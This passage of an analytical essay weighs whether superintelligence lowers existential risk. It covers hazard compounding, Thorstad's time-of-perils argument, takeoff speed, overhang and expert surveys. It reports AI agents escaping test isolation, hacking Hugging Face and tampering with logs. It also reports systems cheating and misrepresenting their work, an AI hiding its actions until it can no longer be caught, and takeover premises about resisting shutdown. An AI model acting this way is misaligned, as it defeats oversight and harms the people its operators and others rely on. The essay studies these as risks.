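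On nuclear war, Ord cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which the two countries could not renew again. Its expiry date passed in February 2026. A foundation that had provided about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had also stopped funding it. Ord had kept his nuclear estimate low partly because nobody knows of a scientific pathway by which a war with today's arsenals would kill everyone. He thought arsenals would most likely grow, which would weaken that reassurance.

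Pandemics matter most for the comparison because they make up nearly all of the non-AI risk in Ord's separate figures. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two, but Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Scientists continue to make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly for research, and laboratories have a worse record of leaks than most people realise. Ord adds that language models could help more people learn to make a dangerous pathogen. A world that stopped just short of superintelligence would keep those models, so its pandemic risk could well be higher than before they existed.

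### What a constant hazard adds up to

If the hazard is h in every period, the chance of at least one catastrophe over n periods is

1 − (1 − h)^n

In the earlier example, a risk of 0.1 per cent a year compounds to 63 per cent over a thousand years (1 − 0.999^1000). Ord's separate figures for climate, nuclear war, pandemics and natural events combine to about 3.5 per cent a century. That is roughly 0.036 per cent a year, about a third of the annual risk in that example.

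His total of 1 in 6 implies more. If AI accounts for 1 in 10, everything else must come to about 7.4 per cent a century, so about 4 per cent comes from dangers outside those four headings. The time it takes for the accumulated risk to reach 10 per cent, Ord's figure for AI, depends heavily on which dangers one counts:

| Dangers counted | Risk per century | Time to reach 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
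| Climate, nuclear war and natural events | 0.2 per cent | about 5,000 years |
| The same plus pandemics | 3.5 per cent | about 290 years |
| Everything except AI, from the total of 1 in 6 | 7.4 per cent | about 140 years |

Leaving out pandemics makes the wait about seventeen times as long. Nuclear war, which Vinge feared, makes very little difference here, at least on Ord's numbers and if only existential catastrophes count. The table excludes a war that killed a billion people but left civilisation able to recover.

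Using 10 per cent as the risk of the singularity is also a problem. Ord's figure is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the century, and superintelligence might not arrive by then. Someone deciding whether to build it would want to know the risk of going ahead. If the chance of its arrival this century is one half and all the AI risk comes from superintelligence, the 1 in 10 becomes 1 in 5, and the 290 years become about 620.

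The calculation depends even more on the assumption that the risk stays constant from century to century. If it starts at 3.5 per cent and halves each century, the total never exceeds about 7 per cent, so it never reaches Ord's figure for AI. If it doubles each century instead, the total passes 10 per cent in just under 200 years. Ord's figures cover only one century, so they give no reason to favour one of these patterns over another.

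Uncertainty about the hazard also matters. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 per cent a year. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the risk over a thousand years is about 43 per cent, because there is an even chance that the hazard is zero. Using a single best guess for the whole thousand years will therefore tend to overstate the danger.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that it is a mistake to focus on cumulative risk rather than the risk in a given period. The argument for the singularity is open to a similar criticism. Superintelligence would remove the full 63 per cent risk only if it kept the hazard away for the whole thousand years. If it made one century safe and the old dangers then returned, it would have prevented only that century's share of the risk.

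### The time of perils

Anyone who makes this argument is therefore predicting that risk will stay high without superintelligence and become very low with it. The hope of lasting safety is a version of the time of perils hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives the present period. People often credit the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought human power was growing faster than human wisdom.

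Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked out how much depends on the hypothesis. He begins with a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is the sum of v × (1 − r)^i over all centuries i, which comes to

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries like ours. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand. Reducing this century's risk alone by some fraction adds that fraction of a century's value, however high the risk is, because the survivors face the same danger in the next century. Halving the risk, for example, is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20 per cent or at 2 per cent.

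The result changes if the danger is temporary. Let the risk be 20 per cent for N centuries and much lower afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth of its level is then worth this many centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's prose gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 per cent and an N of 2, but his formula and table give 16.) The benefit is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. Spending a lot on safety makes sense for the weekend, but over the year the person will almost certainly die anyway, so enjoying the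 time left makes more sense.

Thorstad thinks nobody has given good reasons to expect such a fall in risk. People who call present risk high usually say new technology has given humanity unprecedented power to destroy itself. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning, risk will probably rise.

But he was disputing the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and the singularity could be the safer course even if that claim is false. With Ord's background risk of 3.5 per cent a century, a 10 per cent gamble would break even after about 290 years if superintelligence removed the background hazard entirely, about 580 years if it halved the hazard, and about 2,900 years if it cut the hazard by a tenth. Even a small reduction would therefore be enough if it lasted for millennia, but no institution or defence has a record that justifies much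 confidence that it would.

### How superintelligence might lower the risk

Superintelligence might help people act together. In the extreme case, a single authority would use it to manage existential risks for the whole world. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote, citing a 2014 book by Bostrom, but leaves it aside as too large a subject for one paper. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, calls the omission "a big asterisk on his argument". The criticism is fair, because an argument that leaves out AI cannot show that AI would fail to end the time of perils. But people who expect AI to end it still have to explain why.

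Thorstad does discuss unity among nations without AI. Many people already live in countries with at least 5 per cent of the world's population. A world government would represent at most twenty times as many people as such a country, so it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. He considers this far too small a change. The calculation seems to leave out the main benefit of unity, which is that a world government would have no rival to fight a nuclear war with, however little it cared about extinction. His doubt is more persuasive for engineered pandemics, which a small group can cause. A world government could also become a tyranny that nobody can remove, which might itself be an existential catastrophe.

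Another hope is that wealth will pay for defence. Thorstad examines a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which existential risk at a given time is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

As people get richer, extra consumer goods matter less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible society moves workers and research into safety measures. Risk may rise for centuries, but under the right conditions it then falls towards zero. If superintelligence made the world rich quickly, it might shorten the dangerous period.

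Thorstad says this is probably the best argument for the time of perils, but objects that the worst risks come from technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it, and Ord is among those who advise against research on such machines. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

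Ord describes two defences that seem to help only the defender. Equipment that reads all the genetic material in a sample could reveal a new virus in waste water before anyone has symptoms. Indoor air could also be made cleaner with filters or a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill germs without harming people. Superintelligence might make both defences cheaper and better, but neither requires it. If they worked well, the risk of pandemics would fall even without a singularity, and pandemics are the risk that made the constant hazard add up so quickly.

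### New dangers after a singularity

Even if superintelligence dealt with today's dangers, it could bring new ones, and an AI that turns on people is only one of them. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence will confer, together with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. On this view, even an obedient superintelligence might be disastrous, because someone could ask it for a weapon. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible and don't consider other dangers.

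Bostrom's urn gives the same result. Faster research brings both defences and weapons sooner, and the order in which they arrive may decide what happens. A vaccine that arrives a month after the virus can't save the people who have already died. Superintelligence would improve the odds if its owners could foresee a dangerous invention and prepare for it, or prevent others from making it. If many rival groups had superintelligence and none could restrain the rest, the world would still be in the semi-anarchic condition and much more able to destroy itself. Whether a singularity reduces the danger therefore depends on who controls the technology as well as how capable it is.

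### Settlements away from Earth

Vinge proposed a remedy that does not depend on superintelligence. He considered self-sufficient settlements off Earth humanity's best hope for long-term survival, and thought they would probably matter whether or not a singularity occurred. Such settlements could survive a disaster on Earth. Over thousands of years there might be hundreds of separate societies, which could compare their histories by radio and learn which dangers are deadly, much as doctors in the Framingham study did with diet.

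Cost was the main obstacle. In 2007, putting a kilogram into low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000, about the same as in 1980. Vinge opposed any major programme of human spaceflight unless it first aimed to cut this cost at least tenfold. He suggested prizes, or a government promise to buy a fixed tonnage of launches every year at a set price. He also conceded that cheap access to space comes very close to a weapon of mass destruction, so cutting launch costs would add some risk in the short term.

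Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 a century, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. If settlements also protected humanity from nuclear war and climate change on Earth, the non-AI risk implied by Ord's figures for individual risks would fall only from about 3.5 per cent a century to 3.3, because almost all of it comes from pandemics. Thorstad thinks people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to Mars too. He may be underestimating the protection that distance gives against accidental outbreaks. The voyage takes many months, so an outbreak would probably become apparent on the way, though a deliberate attack would be harder to stop.

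Misaligned AI is a more difficult case. Ord thinks it would probably affect all planets if it affected one. *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that dangerous information needs someone to receive it, and that some settlers would deliberately cut off contact for religious reasons or out of fear. Humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of settlements survived. One commenter on the reply objects that an AI set on killing people would not need a receiver, since killer probes are far easier to send across space than human colonies. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, so distance within the solar system offers little protection. Settlements around other stars would be safer, but Thorstad expects none for many millennia.

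A nearby settlement may be useful long before it is fully independent. Another commenter on the reply points out that it need only outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth. Even that would require the settlers to live for years without deliveries from Earth, which no space crew has done yet.

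## What dangers would a rapid intelligence explosion bring?

Many AI researchers doubt that creating superintelligence is less dangerous than living without it, especially if it arrives quickly. Some of their worries are about how fast it would arrive, and others are about how powerful it would be. One way to tell these apart is to imagine the same AI systems arriving over fifty years instead of two. The harms that would disappear are caused by speed, and the rest by superintelligence itself or something else.

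Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could do harm. Dangerous capabilities could develop faster than society's defences, people could lose oversight of AI research, and a company or state could escape the checks on its power. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 18 of whom thought that automating AI research would make all the other risks from AI worse.

### Threats that arrive before their defences

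AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time. Chan and colleagues use this example to show that faster research may help attackers more than defenders.

Suppose a new weapon is ten years of research away, and the defence against it needs two years of research and three years of building factories and distributing the product. If the defenders start now, they finish five years before the weapon arrives. If AI makes all research ten times faster but building and distribution still take three years, the weapon arrives after one year and the defence after 3.2 years, leaving people unprotected for more than two years. With these invented figures, the defence comes too late if research runs at more than about 2.7 times today's speed.

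This harm comes from speed, because the factories would keep up if the same progress took fifty years. A model that matched human experts at designing viruses would be enough, so the harm doesn't require superintelligence. The attackers may also be human. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a report by the research organisation RAND in which people, not an autonomous AI, oversee and carry out an attack with new pathogens.

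Ord expects AI that improves AI to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. Capabilities could advance faster than technical safety research, and faster than companies can deliberate or society can understand what is happening and respond. Seventeen of Field and colleagues' interviewees feared such a lag. AI might help safety researchers as much as it helps anyone else, but a parliament would still need time to debate and pass a law.

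One reply is that physical limits would slow the threats too. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that disruptive inventions depend on experiments, which take time that no amount of intelligence can remove. If two and a half of the weapon's ten years in the example above were laboratory work that nobody could speed up, the weapon would take 3.25 years even with AI, and the defence would be ready just before it. Physical limits therefore help only if they delay the attacker enough. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much, but they expect defences to depend on slow physical work more than threats do, except in largely digital fields. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, although organisations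 may still be slow to protect themselves.

Chan and colleagues also point out that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does so in general. This would give society more time to respond, though how much that helps depends on which fields come first. A few years of superhuman mathematics would be a useful warning, but if AI became very good at biology before there were adequate safeguards against misuse, the harm would come early.

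### Research that people can no longer follow

Automated research would also make supervision harder. Human researchers who no longer write code or run experiments have fewer chances to notice a fault, and may eventually lose the skill to recognise one. There would also be far too much work to read. If a company had the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate, and 5,000 people to supervise them, each person would be responsible for 4,000 AI researchers and could spend about seven seconds of an eight-hour day on each.

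A company would presumably use AI to monitor AI, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Ord warns that a single AI whose goals conflict with its makers' could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. For example, it could choose training data that gave its successor the same goals, and people who tested only the successor's performance might not notice.

This danger comes mainly from delegation. A company that handed over its research gradually, over fifty years, could lose control just as completely, though it would be under less pressure to stop checking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the general problem as a gap:

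G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that have serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI systems do. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is only shorthand, as the paper acknowledges. It still shows that rapid growth in capability does not by itself widen the gap, because control might grow just as fast. Control can also become inadequate before AI surpasses people at everything.

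Another of Ord's reasons depends more on speed. If AI advances in much larger jumps from one model to the next, society gets no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. If progress became ten times faster, each release would contain five years' worth of progress at today's pace. The company could instead release a model every two or three weeks, but then nobody would have time to find out what was wrong with one before the next replaced it. If AI developed over fifty years instead, people could learn from accidents, as they have with aircraft. Ord mentions that such dangers might justify enforced pauses at certain levels of capability and limits on how much capability may rise in a month.

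There is already some evidence that oversight can fail. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their activity.

The assessments that developers publish with their models describe milder forms of the same problem. Chan and colleagues, drawing partly on those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Citing OpenAI's assessment, they also say that recent generations have become harder to oversee. The break-in shows that AI far short of superintelligence can get out of an environment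 meant to contain it, although humans did find out about it, and none of this evidence shows that the systems are hostile to people. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that people would find hard to shut down.

The most hopeful reply is that AI can do safety research too. AI systems have already found better solutions to one safety problem than human experts did. AI should help most with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. It helps least in finding out whether an AI's goals are what they appear to be, because the AI doing the checking may have hidden goals too. A company would also have to devote to safety some of the computing power it could use to get ahead of its competitors.

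### When a few months' lead becomes decisive

Courts restrain governments, and rival states restrain one another, but only as long as nobody can vastly out-think and out-act everyone else. Ord expects AI that improves AI to widen the gap between the leader and a competitor a few months behind. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. They start from an estimate that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. At that rate, a four-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's. If progress were ten times faster and the follower were still four months behind, the leader's software would be about 470 times as efficient.

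A rapid intelligence explosion would make a short lead decisive. A state might turn a modest advantage in military research into an overwhelming one, for example in cyberattacks. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first, which could start a war before anyone had superintelligence.

Power could also shift within a country. People with secret or privileged access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. A ruler who orders an atrocity today needs soldiers and officials to carry it out, and some may refuse. In the longer run, a government that automated their work would need fewer people to cooperate. Spreading the change over fifty years would not remove this danger, but it would give voters and courts longer to prevent it. The danger may not require superintelligence either, only AI good enough to replace those soldiers and officials.

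Only six of Field and colleagues' interviewees brought up the concentration of power, but forecasters take it seriously when asked about it directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same.

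Diffusion might preserve the balance of power, since followers can copy what leaders invent. If progress became ten times faster and the lag between leaders and followers shrank from four months to twelve days, the leader's advantage would be no greater than it is now. Spying might shorten the lag that much, but a company that kept its best systems for internal use would lengthen it. Diffusion would also let many more groups design weapons, a danger Bostrom illustrates with the example of easily made nuclear bombs. Chan and colleagues say AI could make the world more stable if it favours the defender, but they don't claim that it will.

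### Would any superintelligence kill everyone?

The dangers so far are things that could go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill every human being, whoever built it and whatever they intended. The argument has five main premises:

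1. Developers don't design an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, and nobody can read the goals from the numbers.
2. The goals that result will match the intended ones only loosely. Evolution "trained" humans to seek out energy-rich food, and humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take what people need to live, and to stop them from switching it off or building a rival.
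4. It would win any conflict with humanity.
5. Humanity gets only one try. A safety method may work well on an AI too weak to take over and then fail on the first one that is strong enough, and nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

None of these premises involves an intelligence explosion. If they are true, a superintelligence built with the same methods after fifty years of steady progress would be just as deadly as one produced by a rapid explosion, so the harm comes from superintelligence itself.

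The philosopher Will MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, was not persuaded by the comparison with evolution. He argued that developers can test how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations and retrain it if they dislike the result, which evolution could not do. He also argued that an AI with imperfect goals may still have no reason to seize power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agreed that there may be only one critical try but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. He also expected AI to contribute a great deal to safety research before it could overpower humanity.

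I think these replies defeat the claim of near-certainty, but a serious risk remains. Testing a model in unfamiliar situations shows how it behaves when it cannot take over, and it may behave differently when it can. How much people learn before the critical try also depends on speed. If progress is slow, the last system they can safely test will be much like the first dangerous one, but in an explosion the two may be very different. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano himself as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

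The need for physical experiments also bears on the fourth premise. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* observes that catastrophic scenarios typically have the AI invent something like advanced nanotechnology, which would take a long time to develop in a laboratory. But an AI might not need new inventions if it could use hacking, persuasion and existing weapons. It might also be willing to wait. The delay would protect people only if they noticed the danger and used the time to act.

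Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told CityNews that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and that AI companies find them useful for recruiting. He may be right about the recruiting, but an argument can be sound whatever a company's motive for repeating it. His case is stronger against particular scenarios. According to the RAND report, AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards, though this might change if AI became part of the decisions or gained unauthorised access.

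### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The highest estimates come from individuals. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, after a colleague resigned in protest in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but they are answering different questions, and newspapers are more likely to quote alarmed researchers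 than others.

Surveys avoid some of this selection. In December 2024 AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 to take part in a survey, and it released the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), 2,052 people replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies. The main question covered human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a phrase that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

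The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier, but the doubling makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents answered at least 10 per cent, so the median would have been lower if slightly fewer had done so. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The question also sets no deadline and doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, so the 10 per cent is not an estimate of the risk from a rapid one.

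Probability estimates are much higher when catastrophe is defined more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements that a panel of 272 experts gave over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if nothing changes, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But their examples of a catastrophic outcome included $100 billion in financial losses, which humanity would easily survive.

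The Forecasting Research Institute's survey comes closest to comparing fast progress with slow. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2050 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
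| 2100 | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |

Over the century, then, the catastrophe is five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the scenarios also differ in what AI can do. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed itself adds risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one.

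The experts in the same survey seem to have expected powerful AI to add to the world's existing dangers this century without reducing them. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which leaves about 5 per cent for causes other than AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributed roughly 30 per cent of the total risk to AI. The AI risk is then 2 per cent, so other causes again come to about 5 per cent. These estimates for other causes are rough, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on another. The survey does not show whether superintelligence would make later centuries safer.

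## Would a slower path to advanced AI reduce the danger?

Optimists and pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey agreed that the speed of AI development adds to the danger. If they are right, the obvious remedy is to slow down. The world would still get superintelligence, but people would live with each generation of AI for longer before the next arrived.

A slower path would give researchers and lawmakers more time to respond to problems before superintelligence arrives. Suppose ten levels of capability separate today's AI from superintelligence, and AI starts to deceive its testers at level six. Researchers need six months to notice and another year to find a remedy. If progress through all ten levels takes two years, each level lasts about ten weeks. AI reaches level eight before anyone notices the deception, and superintelligence arrives before the remedy does. If it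 takes twenty years, each level lasts two years, and the remedy is ready while AI is still at level six. A thousand safety researchers could also put 2,000 years of combined work into each level, compared with 200 on the faster path. A parliament that took three years to respond with a law would have it in force at level seven on the slower path, but two and a half years after superintelligence on the faster one.

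The example counts only human researchers, but an intelligence explosion would add millions of AI researchers, some of whom could work on safety. It also assumes that the deception is discovered well before it becomes fatal. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how much warning of that kind to expect.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued about the speed of takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected it to be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later took up Hanson's side, but gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

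In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would transform the world before anyone built superintelligence. His test for a slow takeoff, quoted by AI Impacts, is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now, so people would notice.

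Christiano's main reason for expecting AI to improve gradually was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build. If a company could make a fortune from extremely powerful AI, another company could have made a smaller fortune from a weaker version some months earlier. Humans look like a counterexample, because chimpanzee brains resemble ours and chimpanzees have built nothing comparable to human technology. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to make technology. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expected the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly.

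Yudkowsky answered in September 2021, in written conversations published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that their effects would be only a little weaker. He thought self-improving AI could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies away if each fission triggers 0.999 others on average and grows if each triggers 1.001. Although the two reactors are almost identical, after 10,000 rounds of fission the first reaction is about 22,000 times weaker than at the start and the second about 22,000 times stronger.

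He also doubted that weaker AI would change the economy much, because regulation would hold it back. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so AI that designed one in an hour would save little time if approval still took months. He expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

His example of concealment is the most worrying for anyone who counts on early warnings. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. Its ability to conceal might improve quite smoothly, yet the operators would see good behaviour right up to that point.

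So far, some warnings have come early. For example, people found out about the Hugging Face break-in even though the agents had tried to tamper with the records. Such events are more likely if Christiano's view is right. But Yudkowsky never claimed that weaker systems would be harmless, and people learn little about skilful cover-ups from discovering a clumsy one.

Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be fast by everyday standards. He expected years, not decades, between AI that greatly speeds up economic growth and AI that is incredibly powerful. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that "slow" in this debate means "smooth". A smooth takeoff could even finish sooner than an abrupt one, because weaker AI would already be speeding up the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous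 but very steep.

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that it would take less than three months and a 20 per cent chance that it would take more than ten years. If the ten levels in the earlier example took three years, researchers would have their remedy for deception just as superintelligence arrived.

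### What piles up during a delay

Slowing down might also make later progress more sudden. If governments banned larger training runs for five years, chip makers would keep improving chips and researchers would keep thinking of better methods. When the ban ended, developers could use all of these improvements at once. People call this unused capacity an overhang.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of what happens after a ban ends. In one, developers catch up with where they would have been without the ban, and in the other, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped. The paper places the truth somewhere in between.

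Suppose the largest training run doubles in size every year, with cheaper computing and higher spending each multiplying its size by about 1.4. Without a ban, the largest run would be 32 times as large after five years. The table shows what happens with a five-year ban if any catching up takes six months.

| What happens | When training runs reach 32 times today's size | Time spent growing to that size |
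|---|---|---|
| No ban | after 5 years | 5 years |
| Ban, then complete catching up | after 5.5 years | 6 months |
| Ban, then a jump from cheaper computing only | after 8 years | 3 years |
| Ban, then growth at the old rate | after 10 years | 5 years |

If developers catch up completely, the ban gains only six months and leaves a tenth as much time to study the systems in between. If they continue at the old rate, it gains five years without reducing that study time. In the middle case, society gets three more years in total but two fewer years of gradual growth. That could be a bad trade, because time is probably more useful once researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones.

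There is little historical evidence for large overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a burst of catching up. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Fibre-optic cables did catch up with their trend after a pause, but the cause was technical, since the next generation needed three changes to work together. In a discussion of the search, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one contributor says that the American navy may have followed a somewhat similar pattern between the world wars, but that no other great power's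 navy did.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments that combine DNA from different sources, and strict guidelines later replaced the ban. Investors and talented researchers also leave a field that a government has stopped, and the researchers are slow to come back. And AI companies buy so many chips that chip makers would have less reason to improve them during a pause.

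This evidence makes a complete catch-up unlikely, but it can't rule out a partial one. Governments have rarely restricted an important technology and then lifted the restriction, so there are few cases in which an overhang could have appeared. A ban on only the largest training runs would also let companies keep selling AI services, buying chips and improving their methods. Raising the limit a little each year would leave less to catch up on than removing it all at once.

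*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people use "overhang" for different claims. Some mean that an overhang would make a pause harmful, while others mean only that it would make a pause less useful than it looks. The middle row of the table supports the weaker claim but doesn't settle whether a pause would be harmful.

Overhang can even be an argument for hurrying. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* aims to present the best case for a view held by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On this view, a takeoff that starts soon is more likely to be slow and continuous, and time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some time now to have more later. But this trades a certain loss of time now for a later gain that depends on a forecast and on every leading developer actually going slowly.

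### Lost leads and missing test systems

A careful developer that slows down may lose its lead to a careless one. Suppose it is four months ahead and pauses for six months. If it then resumes at its old pace, it will stay two months behind, but if it can make up all the lost time, it will soon regain its lead.

The worry about lost leads is therefore strongest when the worry about overhang is weakest. Someone who uses both against the same pause has to explain why developers would easily reach the level they would have reached without it, but not catch up with their rivals. The two worries can still combine in one way, because the rival is ahead during the last two months of the pause. If it builds something catastrophic then, the careful company's ability to catch up won't help.

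A rule that binds every company avoids this problem, but the leaders stop at the limit while the others catch up, so more companies end up with the most advanced systems allowed. A rule in only one country also helps developers elsewhere. AI Impacts warns that very strict American rules could push companies to leave or quickly make them irrelevant. Agreements between countries might prevent that, if governments could enforce them.

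Another objection is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Until an AI can understand that it is being tested, for example, researchers cannot test how that understanding changes its behavior. On this view, a long delay at today's level would mostly produce research on the wrong systems.

The objection is sound, but it applies only to slowing down too early. If a year of research on near-dangerous systems is worth three years on today's, a two-year delay once those systems exist is worth more than a five-year delay now. Bostrom includes a similar difference between phases in his model of when to launch superintelligence. A company could also give safety researchers access to a new system without selling it to the public. That wouldn't help schools, courts or employers adapt, since they learn mainly from AI that is in public use.

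### Danger with no explosion at all

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote that she would expect advanced AI to be an existential risk even if she knew an intelligence explosion was impossible, though she thought one relatively likely. She rejected the view of some sceptics that there is little to worry about if an explosion is implausible.

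She first argues that companies, governments and researchers all gain from making AI more powerful, and that nothing suggests intelligence peaks at the human level. She also argues that people find it hard to specify what they want. For example, a self-driving car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible would ignore speed limits and pedestrians.

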